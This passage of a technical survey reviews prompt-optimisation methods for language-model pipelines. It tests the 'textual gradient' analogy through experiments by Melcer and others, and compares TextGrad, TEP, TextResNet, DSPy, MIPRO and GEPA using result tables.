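Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the textual gradient a metaphor, but they also describe automatic differentiation as "a strong analogy" for TextGrad. Taken seriously, the analogy implies predictions that experiments can check.

If textual gradients behave like gradients, training on wrong labels should make results worse. In the one-parameter network from the first section, replacing the right answer of 10 with 2 would have changed the derivative from −16 to +16, and gradient descent would have moved $w$ the wrong way. Long training on a few examples should cause overfitting, with the score on those examples still rising after the score on new ones has stalled or fallen. And if the method works because of the chain rule, criticising the answer first and then the prompt should work better than simply asking for a better prompt.

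### Wrong labels, long training and a missing chain

Daniel Melcer and colleagues at Amazon tested all three predictions in December 2025, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They had planned to build on the gradient analogy and tried many ways of doing so before testing the analogy itself. The model calls for the published experiments cost about $42,500.

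Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the tasks and wrote the feedback. The three tasks were GPQA science questions, logic puzzles called Web of Lies, and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators. Each run used 30 training questions, three at each of ten steps. In the unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one without being tested, as in gradient descent. In the validated runs, the optimiser model wrote three candidates at each step, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Validated runs were expensive, so each setting had 5 of them, compared with 30 unvalidated runs.

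Melcer and colleagues created wrong labels by moving each GPQA answer to the next option, giving the puzzles random answers, and adding a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. Each question kept the same wrong label throughout, so there was something consistent to learn. In another setting, the feedback included no correct answer at all. They also replaced the chain of three requests (criticise the answers, criticise the prompt, rewrite the prompt) with a single request for a new prompt.

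The table gives p-values for the unvalidated runs, with the chained version in the first two rows. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. The thresholds are stricter than the usual 0.05 because there were several comparisons for each task.

| Question | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
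| Do wrong labels lower accuracy? | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.0125 |
| Do missing labels lower accuracy? | 0.95 | 0.00006 | 0.056 | 0.0125 |
| Do the chained and one-step versions differ? | 0.33 | 0.0035 | 0.029 | 0.025 |

Wrong labels caused no significant drop in any of the 12 comparisons, which included the one-step and validated versions. The smallest p-value was about 0.2. The chained version beat the one-step version in one of six comparisons, on Web of Lies without validation. The one-step version may have been better on arithmetic, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

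Missing labels did hurt on Web of Lies, in both the chained and one-step versions. Melcer and colleagues think optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, following the format or keeping the answer short, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. A wrong label may be good enough for that, and so better than no label, because it still shows what an answer should look like. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) found something similar after flipping 20% to 60% of the success signals in its training data. Comments on the individual turns of a conversation, which a model wrote without seeing those signals, partly made up for the errors.

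To test for overfitting, Melcer and colleagues ran the optimiser for 100 steps, or ten passes through the training questions. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. Training on wrong labels did not fit the prompts to those labels either. A prompt has room for 30 memorised answers, but the optimiser model kept writing general advice. The absence of overfitting is therefore less reassuring, because the method did not fit the training data any better after the first pass.

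### How far these results reach

The study used one model, and its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) was uneven. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, power was 79% in each comparison of unvalidated runs and 12% in each comparison of validated runs. The validated comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about the effect of wrong labels, and the unvalidated ones could have missed a modest drop in accuracy. Wrong labels in the validation set did lower accuracy in one arithmetic setting (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025), which makes sense because those labels are used to choose which prompt to keep.

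Each task also used a single model call, so the chain ran only from the answer to the prompt. The experiments don't show whether step-by-step criticism helps in a system with several modules.

Results may also depend on how capable the model is. Melcer and colleagues note that earlier work with older models found steady improvement over many steps. They suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt on the first attempt, which leaves less to improve in later steps.

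Other studies did find signs of overfitting. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to improve prompts for smaller models on five benchmarks. The average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. Some gap is expected when prompts are chosen by their validation scores. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts GEPA had optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. It attributes this drop to overfitting, though a low test score could also come from a prompt that did poorly on the training examples too.

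A clearer example comes from *BayesPO* (2026), which searches for prompts using a numerical objective. On one task, the objective improved from 324 to 147 (lower is better) while test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The new prompt contained a length rule that probably suited the six training examples and little else. The gradient analogy predicts this pattern, which appeared here in a method guided by a numerical score instead of written criticism.

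### A false instruction that raised the score

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies succeeded for the wrong reason. The puzzles ask whether each of three people is telling the truth. Occasionally the clues don't settle this and the right answer is "unknown", but Claude was usually wrong when it gave that answer.

The prompt came from a run in which another model call, the critic, marked the answers without access to the correct ones. At one step, Claude had answered "unknown" for everyone. The critic concluded that all three people in one puzzle were telling the truth, although the clues didn't settle whether one of them was. The next call produced the criticism that such puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers". The criticism of the prompt repeated this claim, and the rewritten prompt included it as an instruction. Two rewrites later, the prompt described the puzzles as "ALWAYS"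 designed that way and instructed the model to "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely".

Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections by removing each in turn and by using each alone. The section with the false claim had a clear effect on accuracy. In runs with the correct labels, the feedback had to allow for "unknown", so the prompts gave milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. Claude often followed only part of this advice, gave up early and scored lower.

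A neural network might also learn to ignore a rare answer, since doing so can raise the average score, but it would learn this from how rarely the answer occurs in the data. Here the shortcut came from a factual mistake by the critic, which two more model calls passed on and which happened to help. On puzzles with more undetermined cases, the same feedback would have made the system worse.

### What happens in a longer pipeline

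Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, measured how feedback changes as it passes through more modules. They started with a four-module pipeline that analyses a programming problem, writes code, writes tests and refines the code. They then lengthened it to as many as 20 modules by adding stages that reformatted the code, improved its documentation or tidied its style without changing what the code did.

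TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens with 4 modules to over 32,000 with 20, because each step passed on the earlier criticism and added more. Chen and colleagues call this an exploding textual gradient. A message that long would still fit within the 128,000-token limit they give as an example, but a model can easily overlook a one-line correction in it.

They also tried summarising the feedback at each step. This kept the messages short, but the share of modules that improved their output in response to feedback fell from 36% in the shortest pipeline to 5% in the longest. They call this a vanishing textual gradient. In one illustration, an instruction to change a single comparison sign in a loop turns into advice to "improve algorithm efficiency".

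Their explanation assumes that each step keeps only a fraction $\alpha$ of the useful information:

$$I_k \le \kappa B \alpha^k$$

$I_k$ is the useful information left after $k$ steps, $B$ is the length of the message in tokens, and $\kappa$ is the most useful information one token can carry. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, about 11% of the useful information is left after ten steps, and a message would have to be about nine times as long to make up for the loss. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real pipelines behave this way.

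Numerical gradients can shrink with depth in much the same way, but a small gradient is still correct, and Adam can restore its scale. Textual gradients have no similar operation that can recover a line number once a summary has left it out.

The experiment shows that feedback can grow longer or lose detail in a long chain of modules, but not how often this happens in real systems, where each module would presumably do something useful.

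### Keeping the feedback local

Chen and colleagues propose a method that avoids long chains of criticism. Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP) takes its name from equilibrium propagation, a way to train neural networks by comparing how a network settles on its own with how it settles after a small push towards the right answer. TEP works like this:

1. In the free phase, each module gets its own critic, which marks the output for qualities such as clarity, completeness and consistency. TEP revises the module until the marks settle, for up to 20 rounds.
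2. In the nudged phase, TEP makes a small edit to each module's prompt, aimed at the goal of the whole system, and runs the system again.
3. A language model combines the feedback from both phases into a new prompt.

TEP keeps an edit only if the validation score does not fall. In the artificially lengthened pipeline, the share of useful updates fell from 37% to 33%, while the feedback stayed about the same length. TEP also uses fewer tokens than TextGrad in longer systems. On a medical question-answering system, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per step, but when Chen and colleagues doubled the system's length, TEP used 2,587 tokens per step and TextGrad used 4,224.

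Removing the nudged phase, which leaves only local criticism, cut TEP's score on HotpotQA from 48.7 to 22.3, below the 33.9 the system scored before any optimisation. Apparently, each module can satisfy its own checklist while the system gets worse. Removing the free phase instead cut the score by 11.9 points. TEP therefore depends mainly on the link to the final task, which it makes by trying edits and testing them rather than by passing criticism backwards.

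### Deciding which module is to blame

In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the backward pass but try to direct each criticism to the component that caused the error. If the first summary in the two-hop system leaves out Thom Yorke's name, criticism of the answer prompt may lead the answer writer to guess. Criticism of the summary may make a good summary prompt worse if the answer writer was at fault.

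In TextResNet, a language model splits its feedback on each module into two parts, one about the module and one about its inputs. If the module alone caused the error, a stop signal replaces the feedback about the inputs, and earlier modules receive no feedback. If the inputs caused it, the module's prompt stays unchanged. In the forward pass, modules add their results to a shared record instead of overwriting it, an idea borrowed from residual connections, so the original information is still available when the system looks for the cause of an error.

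TextResNet also chooses which module to update. It counts the criticisms $\rho_k$ that each module has received for its own faults since its last update, and picks module $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(\rho_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\rho_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours the most criticised module. If $\tau$ is 2, a module with five criticisms is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with three.

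Huang and colleagues had four annotators label the feedback from 50 optimisation runs on HotpotQA. The annotators judged about 25% of TextGrad's messages to be specific and correctly addressed, compared with about 85% of TextResNet's. One question was about a Chevrolet engine, and the answer was the "Big Block". TextGrad's feedback got vaguer at each step and ended as advice to improve the retrieval of Chevrolet engine types. TextResNet's feedback recommended a search for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine". This is more specific, but it contains the answer, so it would not help with other questions. The instructions for rewriting prompts do, however, forbid copying such details.

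In another test, they swapped search queries between questions, so that later modules worked from irrelevant material. The feedback on the answer writer correctly identified the inputs as the problem 96% of the time. This is an easy case because the mismatch is obvious. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on harder comparisons set by Wu and colleagues.

The next table shows TextResNet's effect on HotpotQA as Huang and colleagues added its parts to TextGrad one at a time.

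| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.9 |
| With the shared record | 32.2 |
| With feedback split into two parts | 36.7 |
| With the stop signal | 37.7 |
| With the choice of module to update | 46.2 |

The stop signal added only one point, and the largest gain came from choosing which module to work on. That choice uses the split feedback, so better attribution of errors to modules may still account for part of the gain. With the shared record alone, the system scored slightly lower than before optimisation.

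### Comparing the repairs

TEP and TextResNet used the same four benchmarks as Optimas, Wu and colleagues' method with learned local rewards. The table combines results from the three papers.

| Method | HotpotQA | BigCodeBench (programming) | PubMedQA (medicine) | STaRK-Prime (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 33.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 | 40.7 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
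| DSPy | 44.9 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 37.9 | 60.3 | 41.8 |
| TEP | 48.7 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 42.7 |
| Optimas | 50.5 | 38.9 | 69.1 | 50.5 |

Both repairs beat TextGrad everywhere, but their large margins on HotpotQA are due in large part to a weak baseline. The TextGrad and DSPy figures are identical to two decimal places in all three papers. In that setup, TextGrad made the HotpotQA system 9 points worse, even though it was supposed to keep the prompt with the best validation score. TextResNet's 21-point gain over TextGrad is therefore a 12-point gain over the original system. Yin and Wang, however, improved their two-hop systems with the same kind of feedback.

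Elsewhere the differences are small. TextResNet and DSPy are level on PubMedQA, and TEP solved about two more of the 70 BigCodeBench test tasks than TextGrad. TEP did better than TextResNet on all four benchmarks, although TextResNet is the later method and the two papers share two authors.

Optimas scored higher than TextResNet on all four and higher than TEP on three. Both papers leave it out of their main comparisons because, they say, it also trains models and so is a different kind of method. The distinction is reasonable, since Optimas can change more than prompts, but a developer choosing a method would want to know that it scored higher. Huang and colleagues do compare costs, estimating that for about $20 TextResNet reaches 46.2 on HotpotQA while a shortened Optimas run reaches about 27.

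Huang and colleagues also tested whether chain length alone makes feedback fail. TextResNet held up better than TextGrad in chains of up to 20 modules, but the extra modules again contributed nothing useful, and they call this a stress test. On the real benchmarks, TextResNet's gain over TextGrad depended more on how much the modules relied on each other than on chain length. The gain was only 0.4 points on STaRK-Prime, where two modules score the candidates more or less independently.

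### Checking the feedback

If wrong criticism is the problem, another approach is to check it before using it. In *TextualVerifier*, Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025) break a piece of reasoning into steps, have a language model write several checked versions of each step, choose between them by majority vote and put the results back together. They added this to TextGrad at two points and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to refine answers to 412 questions on science and machine learning.

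| What the verifier checked | Accuracy | Extra model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 0 |
| The evaluation of the answer | 70.4% | 5.9 |
| The revised answer | 65.0% | 9.6 |
| Both | 67.2% | 15.1 |

Checking the evaluation gained about nine correct answers out of 412 questions. Checking the revised answer lost about 13 and lowered accuracy on the machine-learning questions by 18.8 points. A check by another model call can evidently also be wrong, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

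More checking didn't reliably help either. In a separate test on 70 mathematics problems, using one checked version of each step raised accuracy by 1.4 points (one problem), using four raised it by 5.7 points (four problems), and using five gave no improvement. Differences this small may well be due to chance. Situmorang and colleagues later tried four designs that checked only the evaluation, with overall gains of 1.2 to 5.3 points. Checking the evaluation looks mildly useful, but it takes noticeably more resources.

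### Which parts of the analogy survive

The computation graph is the part of automatic differentiation that carries over best to text. The optimiser can use it to identify which prompts could have caused a failure, and TextResNet's results suggest that this helps most when modules depend closely on each other. The familiar programming interface also works, whether or not the theory is sound.

The feedback has some of a gradient's usefulness because it suggests how to change a prompt, which a score alone cannot do. *Feedback Descent* (2025) calls it a "heuristic directional cue" and says it lacks gradient descent's convergence guarantees. Melcer and colleagues found that on both Web of Lies and arithmetic, feedback from examples beat simply asking Claude to improve the prompt, so the examples help, even if their labels help less than expected.

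Textual gradients do not follow the arithmetic of numerical gradients. In the one-parameter network, the derivative is 0 once the output is right, so training stops changing $w$. A language model asked to criticise a correct answer, however, will usually find some fault. *STEVE* (2026) warns that such criticism can be random or stylistic, and can make the prompt worse. LLM-AutoDiff avoids this by criticising only the failures.

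Averaging numerical gradients over 100 examples instead of 4 cuts the random error to a fifth, but joining written criticisms together does not average out their errors. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) found that batches of 100 often produced longer feedback that covered many issues and could reverse direction between steps. In one run, the feedback encouraged detailed explanations at steps 2 and 4, then criticised the prompt at step 6 for encouraging them.

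Written feedback therefore seems better suited to proposing changes than to deciding which ones to keep. Melcer and colleagues examined this in a further experiment on Web of Lies, using the critic. Writing one candidate prompt per step and keeping it only if it scored higher on the validation questions was not significantly better than accepting every rewrite. Writing five candidates and testing them all was significantly better, which suggests that validation helped mainly by finding good prompts among several attempts, and less by rejecting bad ones.

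## How do DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA optimise a system without a backward pass?

In the last section's experiments, written criticism was more useful for suggesting new prompts than for deciding which ones to keep. An optimiser can therefore drop the backward pass and instead change a prompt, run the whole system and check whether the score rises. Random changes would rarely help, so it needs a good source of candidates and a way to choose between them without much computation. DSPy's original compiler collects worked examples, MIPRO adds written instructions, and GEPA rewrites the instructions based on what went wrong.

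### DSPy: declare the modules, compile the prompts

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compared writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand. In DSPy, the programmer declares what goes into each module and what should come out, and leaves the wording to software. The two-hop system looks roughly like this:

```python
class TwoHop(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
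        self.search = dspy.Retrieve(k=3)
        self.summarise = dspy.Predict("question, passages -> summary")
        self.write_query = dspy.Predict("question, summary -> query")
        self.write_answer = dspy.Predict("question, summary, passages -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        docs1 = self.search(question).passages
        summary = self.summarise(question=question, passages=docs1).summary
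        query = self.write_query(question=question, summary=summary).query
        docs2 = self.search(query).passages
        return self.write_answer(question=question, summary=summary, passages=docs2)
```

DSPy expands a signature, a string such as `question, summary -> query`, into a basic prompt, using the field names as clues to the task. The one-line prompt quoted in the first section, which asks for a query given a question and a summary, has this form. Replacing `Predict` with `ChainOfThought` adds a field in which the model reasons before it answers.

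Khattab and colleagues took this design from PyTorch and Chainer. The programmer first creates the modules, so DSPy can track them, and then connects them with ordinary Python, including loops and branches. Each module's parameters are its instruction, its worked examples and the choice of model. The compiler takes the program, some training questions and a metric, and returns the same program with better parameters.

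### Examples from successful runs

The simplest compiler fills in the worked examples. The training set usually contains only questions and final answers, so nobody has written a good summary or a good second query for it to copy. DSPy gets them by bootstrapping:

1. Run the program on training questions and record the execution traces.
2. Keep the traces whose final answers pass the metric.
3. Treat each module's input and output in those traces as a worked example for that module.

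If the system answers the Radiohead question correctly, the summary that mentions Thom Yorke becomes an example for the first module, and the query "Thom Yorke date of birth" becomes one for the second. A bad intermediate output can also become an example if the final answer happens to be correct. For instance, a model that has memorised Yorke's date of birth could answer correctly after a useless search. DSPy therefore tries several random sets of examples and keeps the set with the best validation score, which takes a few thousand runs of the program. A compiled program can also serve as the teacher that produces examples for the next round.

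Khattab and colleagues tested this in 2023 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and HotpotQA. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Task and program | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | None | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | Bootstrapped twice | 61.7 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning | With human-written reasoning | 72.4 | 33.7 |
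| GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning | Bootstrapped | 72.9 | – |
| GSM8K, comparison of five attempts | Bootstrapped | 76.0 | 40.2 |
| HotpotQA, two searches | Random | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| HotpotQA, two searches | Bootstrapped | 39.6 | 36.4 |

With GPT-3.5, examples the system produced itself were as good as human-written reasoning. The direct-answer program gained a lot because the model had reasoned inside the answer field in the bootstrapped examples, and new answers followed that pattern. Those examples passed the metric because it scored only the final number. Models that reason without prompting would gain less from such examples.

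Khattab and colleagues also used compiled Llama 2 programs to generate training data for T5-Large, a model with only 770 million parameters. They used 200 labelled questions and 800 unlabelled ones. After fine-tuning, T5-Large answered 39.3% of the HotpotQA development questions exactly.

### MIPRO: learning which combinations work

MIPRO, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, optimises instructions and examples together, whereas bootstrapping leaves the instructions unchanged. It first bootstraps several sets of examples for each module. An optimiser model then writes several instructions for each module, using a summary of the training data, a description of the program and some successful runs.

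The remaining problem is to choose one instruction and one set of examples for each module. In the later comparison with GEPA, MIPROv2 (the version in DSPy) had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples to choose from for each module. That gives 324 combinations for one module and about 34 million for the three modules of the two-hop system.

MIPRO therefore learns a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real system that predicts which combinations will score well. It uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides the combinations tried so far into a better group and a worse group. It then looks for a new combination $c$ with a high value of

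$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the estimated probability of finding $c$ in the better group and $g(c)$ is the same for the worse group. Suppose MIPRO has tried 20 combinations and put 5 in the better group. One instruction for the query writer appears in 3 of those 5 and in 3 of the other 15, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Another appears in 1 of the 5 and 6 of the 15, for a ratio of 0.5. MIPRO will favour the first. The real estimator smooths these counts, so that an instruction with an unlucky start still has a chance, and it models the modules' choices jointly.

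This method assigns credit statistically. If scores tend to be higher when the summariser has a certain prompt, whatever the other modules are using, that prompt gets the credit, and nobody has to find out why any particular run failed. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time, which was no more effective and much slower, partly because a better summary may not raise the score until the query writer uses it.

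MIPRO saves rollouts by scoring each combination on a small random batch of training questions. It periodically takes the combination with the best average score so far and runs it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest on the full set.

The table shows test scores for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five runs. The "instructions" column is MIPRO without examples, and the "examples" column is bootstrapping with random search.

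| Task | Original | Instructions | Examples | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (claim checking) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| Iris flowers | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
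| Iris flowers, misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |

MIPRO scored highest on five of the seven tasks, although its lead on ordinary HotpotQA was too small to be significant. Examples mattered more than instructions on every task except one. That task had extra rules that set the answer's format according to whether it was a person, a date or a place, which a few examples cannot easily convey.

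The last row came about because the prompt accidentally spelt one species "versicolour" instead of "versicolor". This lowered the example-only method's score by 35 points, and rewriting the instructions helped to recover the lost points.

MIPRO generates its instructions before the search begins, so if every candidate prompt for the query writer has the same flaw, the surrogate model can help select the least bad prompt but cannot correct the flaw.

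### GEPA: read the trace, rewrite one prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new prompts throughout the search, using what happened in recent runs. The method of Agrawal and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the original system on every validation task and record each score.
2. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original system.
3. Choose one of its modules, taking them in turn.
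4. Run the parent on three training tasks. Record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any messages from the evaluator.
5. Give an optimiser model the module's current prompt and this record, and ask for a new prompt.
6. Run the changed system on the same three tasks, and discard it unless the average score improves.
7. If it survives, run it on every validation task and add it to the pool.

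GEPA repeats steps 2 to 7 until it has used up its rollouts, then returns the candidate with the best average validation score. The request in step 5 asks the optimiser model to record any general strategy that worked and any specialised facts about the task, because these facts may not be available later.

In TextGrad, feedback on the answer passes through several model calls before it reaches the query writer's prompt. In GEPA, the optimiser model receives the query writer's own inputs and outputs. The evaluator can also provide feedback on individual modules. For HotpotQA, this feedback lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found after each search. After the failed search for "Radiohead origin date", it would list the article on Thom Yorke as missing. For code, the feedback might be compiler errors, and for a task with format rules, it might be a list of the rules the answer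 broke.

These messages help a lot with credit assignment, but somebody has to write the function that produces them, and for HotpotQA that function needs a list of the right documents for each question. More detailed feedback is not always better. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), a study of removing personal information from documents, GEPA's final score on one task was about 0.69 with simple scores as feedback and about 0.56 with detailed feedback alone. The study's best results came from starting with simple scores and switching to detailed feedback later.

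Testing a new prompt on three tasks is a crude filter. If a system gets 60% of questions right and its results on each run were independent, a new prompt no better than the old one would pass about a third of the time. The real figure should be lower, because both prompts face the same three questions. The full validation run catches most such mistakes but uses many more rollouts. HotpotQA has 300 validation questions, so a prompt that fails the first test uses 6 rollouts and one that passes uses 306. The 6,871 rollouts that Agrawal and colleagues allowed for one HotpotQA run would be enough for at most 21 passing prompts.

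### Choosing a parent

The obvious parent is the candidate with the best average score, but this tends to trap the search. In one run, the first rewrite was a clear improvement, and GEPA then spent the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it further. GEPA's standard rule instead favours candidates that are best at something. Suppose three candidates have these scores on three validation tasks:

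| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

B scores best on tasks 1 and 3, and C scores best on task 2. GEPA picks each with probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads, so it chooses B two-thirds of the time and C one-third. It never chooses A as a parent, although A has the best average and is the candidate GEPA would return if the search stopped now. The reasoning is that C's prompt must contain something useful for task 2 that the others lack, and a rewrite may keep it while fixing the rest.

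Before picking a candidate, GEPA also removes any that are dominated. For example, a candidate D that scored 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 would tie with B on task 1, but GEPA would remove it because B scores at least as high on every task and higher on task 3. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, ties are very common, because every candidate that gets a question right is joint best on it. The rule then chooses among the remaining candidates roughly in proportion to how many questions each gets right, and its main effect is to spread the attempts over many candidates.

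Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. (IFBench tests whether answers obey precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information.)

| Rule | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | – |
| Always the best average | 58.3 | 45.3 | 30.4 | 85.5 | 6.1 |
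| The best four (beam search) | 57.3 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 81.1 | 5.1 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 12.4 |

GEPA's rule for selecting candidates doubled the average gain compared with always choosing the candidate with the best average score. On HotpotQA, though, the simpler rule achieved 16 of GEPA's 20 points of improvement, so most of the improvement there came from rewriting prompts and testing them.

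An optional step, Merge, combines two candidates that descend from the same ancestor but have improved different modules. If one has a better summary prompt and the other a better query prompt, the merged system gets both. Merge raised the average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3, mostly because the IFBench score fell by 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues suspect they used Merge at the wrong times.

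### The prompt for the second query

A GEPA run with GPT-4.1 Mini produced the long prompt for the second search query described in the first section. The prompt tells the module to look for missing documents and explains where to find them. First-hop documents often cover only one entity, and the missing ones are often about a related or broader entity that the summary mentions but the question does not. For example, if the summary covers a song and the question asks for the album, the query should look for the album. The module should check the summary for such entities, decide which one could supply the answer, and write a short, precise query about it.

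If the summary states that Thom Yorke is Radiohead's singer, this strategy leads to a search for Yorke. Much of the prompt describes the pipeline, such as what the first search did and what the next module will need. A model that handles only one call lacks this information unless the prompt supplies it, and MIPRO's worked examples can convey it only indirectly.

### Results with GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimisers on six tasks. They gave every method about the same number of rollouts.

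| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 38.0 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 78.6 | 49.3 | 58.2 | – |
| Trace (OptoPrime) | 60.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 74.2 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 3.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 5.6 |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 6.1 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 94.5 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 12.2 |
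| GEPA, prompts from Qwen3 8B | 65.7 | 54.7 | 49.8 | 90.1 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 9.0 |

GEPA came first among the four optimisers on every task, but some of the margins are small or uncertain. On LiveBench-Math, it led TextGrad by 0.3 points. It led TextGrad by 12.7 points on AIME-2025, a school mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems. Each system attempted every problem five times, so the lead is 19 answers out of 150, equivalent to about four problems, and repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence.

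The comparison also favours GEPA in one respect. TextGrad and Trace received the same general feedback, but their software could not use comments on individual modules. Their scores therefore don't show how well they would have done with a list of the missing documents after each search. Even so, TextGrad gained 24 points on HotpotQA. It made a HotpotQA system 9 points worse in the experiments comparing Optimas with its rivals, described in the last section, so a baseline's score evidently depends heavily on who sets it up and how.

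Of the 17 people who wrote the GEPA paper, four also worked on the original DSPy paper and five on MIPRO, including its lead author, Krista Opsahl-Ong. They are unlikely to have run MIPROv2 badly through ignorance, but they had an interest in the newer method succeeding.

To test transfer, shown in the last row of the table, Agrawal and colleagues optimised the prompts with Qwen3 8B, then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts kept about three-quarters of the gain and, on average, beat those from the three rival methods that had optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. This fits the content of the query prompt, which is mostly about the task and the pipeline, with very little about any one model's behaviour. The result also means that a developer could optimise with a cheap model and deploy an expensive one, although the whole set of GPT-4.1 Mini experiments cost less than $500, including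 $86 for GEPA.

GEPA's prompts contain instructions but no separate worked examples, and are up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's. Agrawal and colleagues see this as reversing the earlier finding that examples matter most, and attribute the change partly to newer models following instructions better.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues could also train the weights of Qwen3 8B. They used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the section on numerical gradients, with 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

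| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 2.6 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 3.7 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 9.6 |

GRPO scored higher on AIME, 38% to 32%. The gap is nine answers out of 150, equivalent to fewer than two problems, so it is weak evidence about which method is better at mathematics.

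GEPA's overall lead is about 6 points, and over 90% of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. In both, the evaluator's messages listed the documents that were still missing, while GRPO received only a score. This supports the central argument of Agrawal and colleagues that a score omits most of the information in a rollout. The lead might therefore be much smaller on tasks where the evaluator can provide only a score, as the two mathematics results suggest.

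The GEPA paper reports that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full run used 3,593 rollouts, and a developer couldn't have known after 678 that no later prompt would be better. Across full runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used for validation, and it learned from only 79 to 737 training rollouts before reaching its best prompts.

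Better settings might have helped GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, and mostly trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA kept a similar lead. Ziems and colleagues used the same GRPO software with 36,000 rollouts and gained 10 points with Qwen3 on their version of HoVer, compared with 3 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, though the two groups' systems differed.

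A developer with access to the weights can optimise both the prompts and the weights. Ziems and colleagues got their best average by running MIPROv2 before GRPO. *P^2O* (2026) combines GRPO with GEPA by using a quarter of each training round's rollouts to improve the prompts.

### Tests by other groups

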